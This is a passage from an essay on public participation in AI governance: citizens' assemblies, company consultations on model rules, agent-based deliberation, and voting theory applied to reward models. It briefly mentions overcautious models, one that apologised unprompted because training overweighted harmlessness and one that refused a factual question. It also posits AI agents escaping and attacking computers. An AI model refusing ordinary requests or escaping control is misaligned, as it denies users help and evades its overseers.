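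That reply avoids Lafont's objection but concedes the opposite one, that politicians can ignore the result. Ireland's method deals better with both. The assembly could not change the constitution, but everyone could vote on its proposal, and the government could not easily ignore it.

Other critics think assemblies are based on a mistaken view of politics. They argue that people mostly form and defend their opinions as members of lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and movements. These groups compromise because they expect to meet again, and they accept defeat because they may win next time. Strangers who meet for four weekends have little reason to do either, and after they disband nobody is left to fight for their proposals.

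A long American dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys shows what such a lasting public can achieve. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument until patients and donor families forced their way in. The participants took ten years to settle on a formula that most of them could accept, though not everyone was happy with it.

The critics are right that recommendations need organised supporters. Ireland's votes on marriage and abortion followed years of campaigning, and the campaigners were ready to take up the assemblies' proposals. But AI can change a great deal in ten years, and long-standing groups do not represent everyone. No union, for example, represents people whose jobs AI might abolish before they are old enough to work. An assembly could give them a hearing, provided that a party or movement then adopted its conclusions.

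### Which tasks suit an assembly

Citizens' assemblies work best for decisions that depend on values and can wait a few months, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress.

Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing AI incidents. When a swarm of AI agents escapes and attacks other people's computers, investigators may have only hours to find out how it escaped, and they need specialised knowledge to do so. Explaining the weakness to a hundred members of the public could also help someone repeat the attack. An assembly could not meet in time to choose the emergency response either.

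An assembly could, however, decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency. Before the June letter to Anthropic, for example, an assembly could have proposed what evidence such an order should require and how soon it should expire. Officials could then have acted within a day, but only under limits the public had helped set.

Assemblies can also judge afterwards whether officials kept to the limits. They would need some legal power to obtain evidence, because officials who had broken the rules would not volunteer it. Some of the evidence would be secret, so the members might have to rely on an inspector with security clearance, but they would still decide whether the explanation was good enough.

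| Task | Suited to an assembly? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and acceptable risk | Yes | Depends on values and benefits from time |
| Diagnosing an incident | No | Needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy |
| Choosing an emergency response | No | Cannot wait for a meeting |
| Limiting emergency powers in advance | Yes | Officials can act fast within agreed bounds |
| Reviewing what officials did | Yes, with access to evidence | Asks whether they respected public rules |

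### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

None of these national panels could speak for the rest of the world, so campaigners have tried to connect local assemblies to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. A five-minute speech from each delegation would have taken over 13 hours in total.

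At the Dialogue, Davies and colleagues launched the plan set out in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international bodies would create "docking points", places in their procedures where officials have to hear and consider the results. Without docking points, a local assembly could deliberate well and still have nowhere to send its report. Davies and colleagues also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and for deliberation across borders.

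The Citizens' Track on AI is at an early stage. Its interim secretariat, the British group Connected by Data (2026), has published a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation in AI and hopes for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The project had no dedicated budget at the end of July. In September its organisers were still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies, according to the project's website.

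The UN has been encouraging but has offered little that a citizens' assembly could use. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement among participants: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation among many kinds of organisation. None of these gives citizens' assemblies a role. Even a formal role in the Dialogue would not give them much power, because the Dialogue cannot bind governments or companies.

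### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore thinks the best process would be a worldwide series of in-person assemblies, but fears there may not be time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she therefore proposes starting with a faster process and replacing it as slower methods catch up.

1. **Consultation by AI.** Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI, showing where regions disagree.
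2. **Online deliberation.** People from many countries discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. **Assemblies and referendums.** Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with popular votes where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

Only a few companies could run the first tier. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Even if nobody used more than one of them, the three together would leave out roughly five billion people. Landemore admits that this exclusion would limit the draft's legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again.

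That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, and they could win it because the constitutions could still be changed. If AI brought about lock-in within a few years, people left out of the initial decisions might never get a say.

The AI models could also distort what people told them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions considered and dropped. This would help outsiders spot a bad summary, but models from a handful of companies may share the same bias. The companies would also be using their own products to ask the public how to govern companies like them, which is the problem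 of the Belgian panel on a far larger scale. An independent body could write the questions and publish the anonymised answers for anyone to analyse.

Landemore does not expect the finished constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but not to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The Declaration also gained its influence slowly, whereas Landemore wants to start with chatbots because she thinks there may be only a few years to act.

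## Public input into the rules companies give their models

In the first tier of Landemore's plan, companies would ask their users what AI should do. Companies have been asking smaller groups since 2023, and Anthropic has trained a model on the answers, which showed that public views can change how an AI behaves, at least a little. But in every case so far, the company has decided which views to use.

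### How an opinion becomes behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to give the kinds of answers they want. They usually introduce rules for the model during fine-tuning. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model writes two answers to a question and a grading model picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Over many choices, the first model learns to write answers that the grader would pick. The principles are in ordinary language, so people with no technical training can suggest them.

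Turning public views into behaviour takes seven steps:

1. Organisers decide whose views count and recruit a sample of those people.
2. The participants propose statements about how an AI should behave.
3. They vote on one another's statements.
4. Organisers select the statements with enough support.
5. They rewrite these as principles.
6. Engineers train a model on the principles.
7. They test whether its behaviour has changed.

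The public takes only the second and third steps, and whoever takes the others can change the result a great deal.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic went through all seven steps with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered collectively from the public.

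A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials without this filter had been confused and written off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that means the filter probably excluded at least four in ten adults, including most of those who knew least about AI.

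Participants used Polis, a website that shows people statements by others and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, which looks like the number of votes per statement.)

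The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or impossible to carry out by changing a constitution. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. This left 275 statements. Even if every vote had been cast on these 275, an average of only 139 people would have judged each one.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and the organisers ranked the statements by a score that was high only if both groups agreed. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They based that cut-off on making the two constitutions comparable and the training more likely to work, not on how much support a rule should need. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as principles.

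About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* also lists some of the rejected statements. The two groups disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and about whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither statement was included.

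Even if both statements are left out, people will still ask the model questions on which liberty and the common good conflict, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training, which the company controls. Selecting for consensus identifies rules that nearly everyone can accept, but it leaves the company to settle the disputes.

### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues then compared them.

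| Test | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as a score based on people's choices | 6 (± 9) | 8 (± 9) |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' answers in opinion surveys | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

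The public's rules therefore made the model less biased without making it noticeably less capable. They also changed how it handled some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the model trained on the public's rules gave answers less like the public's own. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the principles on impartiality. People may well want an assistant that doesn't share their politics. A company that only trained a model to imitate the average survey answer would miss this, so companies have good reason to ask people how an AI should behave as well as what they believe.

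The experiment is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's rules faithfully, because nobody could measure this directly. Both models also trained on the same questions, which Anthropic called "likely a mistake", and some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those questions.

The model's behaviour also depended on choices that nobody voted on. An early version replied to "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous answers, because the training had rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. Anthropic fixed this by changing the balance between the two, which it found mattered far more than it had expected. Even if the public writes every principle, it has less control than it seems to if it has no say in such settings.

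Accounts differ on how much of this reached the models that people use. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) claims that Claude 3 "was based on the constitution we created". *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause of that constitution to train a deployed model. The narrower account is more believable because Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 mentions a single added principle, on respect for disability rights.

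### Grants, forums and rankings

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in how to consult the public on the rules AI systems should follow. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for this work. The grants did not commit OpenAI to adopting any rule. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a separate pilot from the same year, in which the Collective Intelligence Project ranked the AI risks that most worried Americans. The ranking was supposed to inform model testing and release decisions.

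Meta, which makes the Llama models, held Community Forums in which a sample of people discussed questions about its products. In a 2023 forum, about 1,500 people from four countries discussed generative AI. Ovadya and colleagues note that Meta intended the forums to be representative but that they only informed its decisions.

OpenAI later collected views on its own model rules, which it calls the Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI did not ask participants to write rules or comment on the whole Spec.

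People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure doesn't show that the public endorsed 80% of the Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so its rankings may sometimes have matched participants' for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

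Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes by reading participants' explanations and having an AI model look for patterns. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Limits that no user can override are at the top. The public therefore had the most influence over the defaults at the bottom, such as the model's tone, where people needed it least because they can already change those defaults for themselves.

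OpenAI reasonably argued for caution because participants had judged each conversation in isolation. Someone might see no harm in a chatbot writing one persuasive political message but object to a million of them, or might allow erotic writing without having thought about how to protect children. But these gaps came from OpenAI's study design, and a citizens' assembly could have discussed such trade-offs.

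OpenAI later published data from a study in which participants wrote their own criteria for a good answer and rated how much each one mattered. Other participants did not see those criteria, so the ratings couldn't show whether anyone else agreed with them. The Polis exercise had been better in this respect because a good idea from one person could win support from the others.

### Who writes the rules now

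Anthropic has since used Claude to interview nearly 81,000 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. Interviews let people raise subjects that no survey writer had thought of, but these users didn't vote on any rule, and the interviews left out people who avoid Claude. The 1,002 people on Polis had more influence over written rules, because statements with enough support went into an experimental constitution.

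Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former employee of the cryptocurrency organisation Arbitrum, calls it the most thoughtful public document on AI values from any major lab, but objects that Anthropic could change it tomorrow. Arbitrum's members, by contrast, can amend their constitution only through a vote and a 37-day process. The essay also criticises Arbitrum's system, in which only about 10% of members took part and one spending proposal passed because its supporters held enough of the tokens that carry votes. The public can read and criticise Claude's constitution but has no procedure for amending it.

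Many people help shape OpenAI's rules for its models, but nearly all of them are its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI also says that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024.

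OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the article, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

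Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. He objected that OpenAI had cut back what were once whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and had described this as removing style guidance. Whether an AI should love humanity is hardly a matter of style, and a panel of ordinary people could have discussed it, but OpenAI settled it internally.

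The new Spec also warns models against privately deciding "what future society should choose", because that would undermine human agency. This warning restrains the model but gives society no new way to choose. A user has real control over her own conversations, where she can change many defaults, but she can't change what the model does for everyone else, even when that affects her.

Ovadya and colleagues agree that people should make most choices about AI for themselves. They see a stronger case for collective decisions when a company's choice has large effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them. Such choices include whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, but not what tone it uses.

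### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to study a model specification or attend meetings about one. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. The agents, described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), interview people and then argue for their views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts and revises a policy.

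Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a 2024 forerunner of the new agents, drafted group statements from people's written opinions and criticisms. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. They had to supply every opinion and criticism themselves, whereas the new agents can respond on a person's behalf.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans took part in three processes for dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10.

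| Process | What the participant did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy by itself | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants completed after each process. The agents recovered only a little over half of the gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings collected during the discussions. People clearly preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but the measures differ on how close having an agent came to taking part directly.

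The human participants never talked with one another, since even "direct" discussion was with AI agents that played other people. Asked whether they would rather have an agent or talk with other humans, participants split about evenly. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents could replace a citizens' assembly, and Anthis and colleagues recommend using them to amplify human input rather than replace it.

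Another experiment used only simulated people to test what gave an agent influence. The researchers ran 5,947 discussions and measured how close each final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence, as did agents that stated preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the other four models, and those running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no detectable difference.

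If the same thing happened with real people, those who knew the tricks would have more power than those who didn't. Once everyone had learned them, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would be full of stubborn, long-winded agents. Organisers could give every agent the same model and word limit. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because some people have good reason not to compromise. One participant complained that an agreeable agent had been "steamrolled". 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a system.

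The agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier test, they drafted rules in ordinary language for governing swarms of AI agents, and the simulated people were satisfied so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another. Everyone can accept many of the sentences in a model constitution until two of them conflict, so agents that settle for agreeable wording would write one poorly.

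Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents for discussions that involve confidential information, such as a company's unpublished safety tests. This could let public values influence decisions now made entirely in private. But people who couldn't see the evidence, or perhaps even the discussion, would have to trust that their agents had represented them well, so the company holding the information would be a poor choice to supply the agents.

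Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to translate, summarise and moderate public debate but leave the judging to people. They argue that people must take part themselves to get much of the value of deliberation, such as changing their minds and coming to understand opponents. The Google DeepMind results support this argument only slightly. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 points after an agent had spoken for them. These changes don't measure whether people came to understand their opponents, and the participants had no human opponents.

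### The Democracy Levels

Companies can describe almost any of these exercises as democratic. To make such claims easier to check, Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, which measure how much power over a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels used for self-driving cars, which show how much of the driving the car does in place of the human.

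| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on how AI may persuade people |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | People make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | People write rules that take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them in a way fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The rules take effect unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
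| L4 | Also starts automatically | Each new model release triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Also governs itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how these processes happen |

Ovadya and colleagues regard Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a step from L0 to L1. The public's statements made up most of a research model's constitution, but Anthropic was free to ignore them in its products. The exercise could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt them.

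**OpenAI's collective alignment study (L1).** Participants' rankings led to some changes in the Model Spec, so this exercise had more effect on a working document. But internal reviewers had to approve every change, and they could weigh the public's preferences against anything else they thought relevant. OpenAI had not committed to a procedure for rejecting proposals. Participants also had less control over the wording than the people on Polis, who could propose rules and vote on them.

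A high level doesn't make a process good. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 for reviewing decisions to remove or keep individual posts because it regularly makes binding rulings, but its members do not represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are more representative but only reach L1. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with an uninformed or unrepresentative group could bind an organisation to a bad decision.

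Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, and the result was binding if 30% of them took part. So few did that the company abandoned the system. The quorum was the obstacle, as in Taiwan's vote on nuclear power, because 30% turnout is almost impossible to reach on a site with a billion users.

### A council to choose the constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, drawn by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years. After a three-month course on AI, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

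The candidates would come from frontier developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models trained under each constitution and warn the Council of risks. It could also recall the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Each new Council could keep, amend or replace the previous choices.

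The Council would choose constitutions rather than write them. People with no technical background could do this, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever supplies the candidates. If only developers submitted workable ones, the Council might approve what the companies already used. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the course, and could try to steer the members as the Belgian panel's organisers did, unless members could call their own experts.

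Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts, and he thinks other customers would start to prefer approved models. The incentive might be weaker than he hopes, because a company could train one version for the government and sell another to everyone else. He explicitly allows models that follow different standards. If companies did this, the Council would give citizens real power over the AI their government uses but only indirect influence over the chatbots they use themselves.

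### Why companies keep the final say

Amodei has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions, but Frazier reports that Amodei doubted existing legislatures could handle such a technical task. Companies also have more specific reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers consider risks that participants couldn't see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale. They also consider whether a model can reliably follow a rule. Anthropic found its training method so complicated that outsiders would have struggled to use it without the original developers.

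OpenAI tries to keep its Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models do, so a Council that normally revised its choices every two years would often be behind. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if organisations invest in better ones. They also argue that companies have a reason to build such processes themselves, because companies can act faster than governments.

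Companies also have less public-spirited reasons for keeping control. In March, OpenAI said that one of the three goals at the start of the Spec was to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". A company that writes its own rules can balance the public's wishes against its legal and commercial interests without saying how much weight it gave each.

The technical reasons justify rejecting a rule that is dangerous or impossible to carry out, but they don't justify unlimited discretion, since even a binding process at L3 allows for decisions that prove infeasible. OpenAI could publish its grounds for rejection before consulting anyone, then explain which of them applied to each proposal it rejected. This would be a small burden if safety and feasibility were its only reasons for rejecting proposals.

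## Combining conflicting views, and allowing more than one future

Even if a frontier developer bound itself to adopt whatever the public wanted, somebody would still have to turn millions of conflicting opinions into one instruction, and the choice of method can decide the result. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust majorities on questions of fact, but he also discovered that a majority's preferences can contradict one another.

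### When every option loses

Suppose a country must choose between a halt to AI development (A), AI that people use only as a tool (B), and rapid automation of most work (C). Three equally large groups rank the options differently.

- The first group is cautious and ranks them A, B, C.
- The second likes tools but would rather have automation than a halt, so it ranks them B, C, A.
- The third wants automation. It thinks tools would bring most of the danger for little of the gain, so its second choice is a halt, and it ranks them C, A, B.

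Two of the three groups prefer a halt over tools, two prefer tools over automation, and two prefer automation over a halt. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. If the country votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
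|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or tools | Halt | Halt or automation | Rapid automation |
| Tools or automation | Tools | Tools or halt | Halt |
| Automation or halt | Automation | Automation or tools | Tools |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any option win by putting it last, and can then truthfully announce that two-thirds of voters chose it.

Cycles arise only if there is a group like the third, whose first and second choices are at opposite extremes. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options fit along one line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the third group ranked tools second, tools would beat both alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) cites evidence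 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, which is another reason to hold a citizens' assembly before a vote. But AI proposals differ in the ownership and safety of the systems as well as in speed, so they may not fit on one line.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. When two or more people rank three or more options, no method of turning their rankings into a collective one can meet all five of these conditions:

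1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. There is no "dictator", a person whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.
5. The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Pairwise majority voting breaks the second condition. Relaxing that condition slightly, so that only strict preferences have to be consistent, doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the only methods this adds give each member of some group a veto.

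The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no referendum, which has only two options, and a method that breaks the fifth condition can still be useful. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to mean that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Still, somebody has to cut the options down to two or choose which condition to give up, and these choices can matter as much as the votes.

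### The ballot inside a training run

AI developers already combine conflicting opinions whenever they train a model on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the main model learns to write answers that score well. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that this method compresses everyone's preferences into a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the method a "hidden ballot".

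According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best possible reward model of the standard kind ranks answers as a Borda count would. A Borda count gives each option points for its place on every voter's list, which is equivalent to ranking options by their average win rate against the others.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X, and that they compare every pair equally often. X wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other two. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. The model therefore learns to prefer Y, although most people think X is best. If the engineers leave out Z, X wins by 60 to 40. The engineers can therefore change which answer wins by adding or removing other answers, even if nobody changes their opinion.

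Y might be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. A Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, because a voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last. The public should know that a company has adopted this rule, but few of the people who click on the better of two answers can know that they are taking part in a Borda count.

Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can choose between options at random. For the cycle above, it would give each option a one-third chance. Random choice might be acceptable on minor questions, such as a chatbot's views on table manners, but hardly on one as serious as whether to halt AI development.

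Some reward models can't represent a preference even when everyone shares it. A linear reward model scores an answer by adding up weighted features, such as length and politeness, so two answers with identical features get the same score even if everybody prefers one of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing adjustments to the scores of individual answers, then finding the smallest adjustment that would make the scores consistent with unanimous and majority preferences. If that adjustment is large, developers could take it as a warning that the model's features can't express what people want.

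### Marking limits instead of picking a winner

Voters could instead mark every option they are willing to accept. In another made-up example, 70% accept a halt, 85% accept tools and 40% accept rapid automation. If an option needs two-thirds of voters to accept it, the permitted set, meaning all the outcomes the public allows, includes a halt and tools but not rapid automation.

| Option | Voters who accept it | If two-thirds must accept it | If two-thirds must reject it to close it |
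|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 70% | Open | Open |
| Tools | 85% | Open | Open |
| Rapid automation | 40% | Closed | Open |

This can't produce a cycle, because whether an option is permitted depends only on its own number. It also avoids Arrow's theorem, because nobody ranks the permitted options, and voters mark where the acceptable options end on their list, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

The last column shows how much depends on the default. If ruling out rapid automation takes a two-thirds majority, the 60% who reject it are too few. For a technology that could do permanent damage, it makes more sense to require two-thirds to permit it, despite the drawbacks of delay. There also has to be a fallback in case no option gets enough support. Otherwise developers would go on deciding, as they do now.

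Somebody still has to choose among the permitted options. The public could choose by simple majority, which can't produce a cycle when there are only two options, or an elected legislature could choose and later reverse its decision. If developers chose, the public would have only a veto, and competition would push developers towards the fastest permitted option. It seems best for a legislature to make decisions that affect everyone, provided it prefers options that keep the others available. For example, a country that halts can adopt AI tools later, but it may find it hard to halt once it depends on them.

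In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends approval voting, in which people mark every option they approve of and the one with the most marks wins. Tools would win here with 85%. A permitted set has no single winner by design, so people can learn more, or a new generation can take over, without having to reverse a decision. It also requires less of voters, who may have a good idea of what they couldn't tolerate but very little idea of the best future for the world.

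The method also has weaknesses. People who want a halt could mark tools as unacceptable just to eliminate a competing option. This would work only if more than a fifth of those who accept tools did it, but a halt would drop out if only 4 voters in 100 withdrew their support for it. And the 30% who can't accept a halt might still get one.

### Agreement across groups

A two-thirds rule can ignore almost a third of the population, even if the same people lose every time. Polis, the website that Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI, gives such groups more protection. It sorts participants into groups by how they vote and scores each statement by what The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* calls group-informed consensus:

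Score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) ÷ (total votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of that group would agree. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one-half before anyone has voted and hardly matter once many people have voted.

If 60% of each of two large groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement with 95% agreement in the first group and 35% in the second scores only about 0.33, even though its average agreement across the two groups is higher (65% against 60%). If the first group has 900 members and the second 100, 89% of all participants support the lower-scoring statement. The project intends this, because it wants even one small, united group to be able to keep a statement from scoring highly.

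The protection depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and a different sorting method spreads the second statement's supporters evenly, so that 65% of each group agree with it. Its score rises to 0.42 without any vote changing, and it beats the first statement if that one still has 60% support in both groups. The project's *Opinion Group* page says there is no single right way to detect the groups.

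Connor, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it treats consensus as a pattern for a computer to find rather than something people achieve by talking. The criticism is fair when someone presents a high consensus score as the outcome of a debate. The score is more useful for finding limits that opposing groups already share, which an assembly could then discuss.

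### What people would want if they knew more

Voting and Polis both start from what people think now, which may be wrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence act instead on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the people we wished to be.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his wish. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to correct mistakes like this for everyone. It would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would change as they learned and grew up together, and act where the predicted wishes agreed.

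Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Rankings don't show how strong or clear a preference is, and Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop people destroying it, but not to fill everyone's life with it. The system would leave options open where humanity hadn't yet decided, and would shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

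These rules resemble a permitted set, but Yudkowsky had doubts about them before he finished the essay. He worried that demanding broad agreement for every change would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first version. He wanted that version to serve only as a way of asking humanity what should replace it.

The proposal would give the public very little control, because a prediction of what people would want replaces their actual decision. Yudkowsky says that between humans, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But if it announced that humanity's deeper wishes required something nearly everyone hated, people could not tell whether it had reached a profound insight, contained a programming error, or been rigged by a programmer.

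Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But an American from 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage and rejected that future entirely. A check by people alive today could likewise block moral progress, but without one they would have to trust the machine completely. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and he describes its central step as "something complicated".

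### A parliament of moral views

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leave more room for disagreement. They propose that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. Bostrom (2009) had earlier described the idea as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

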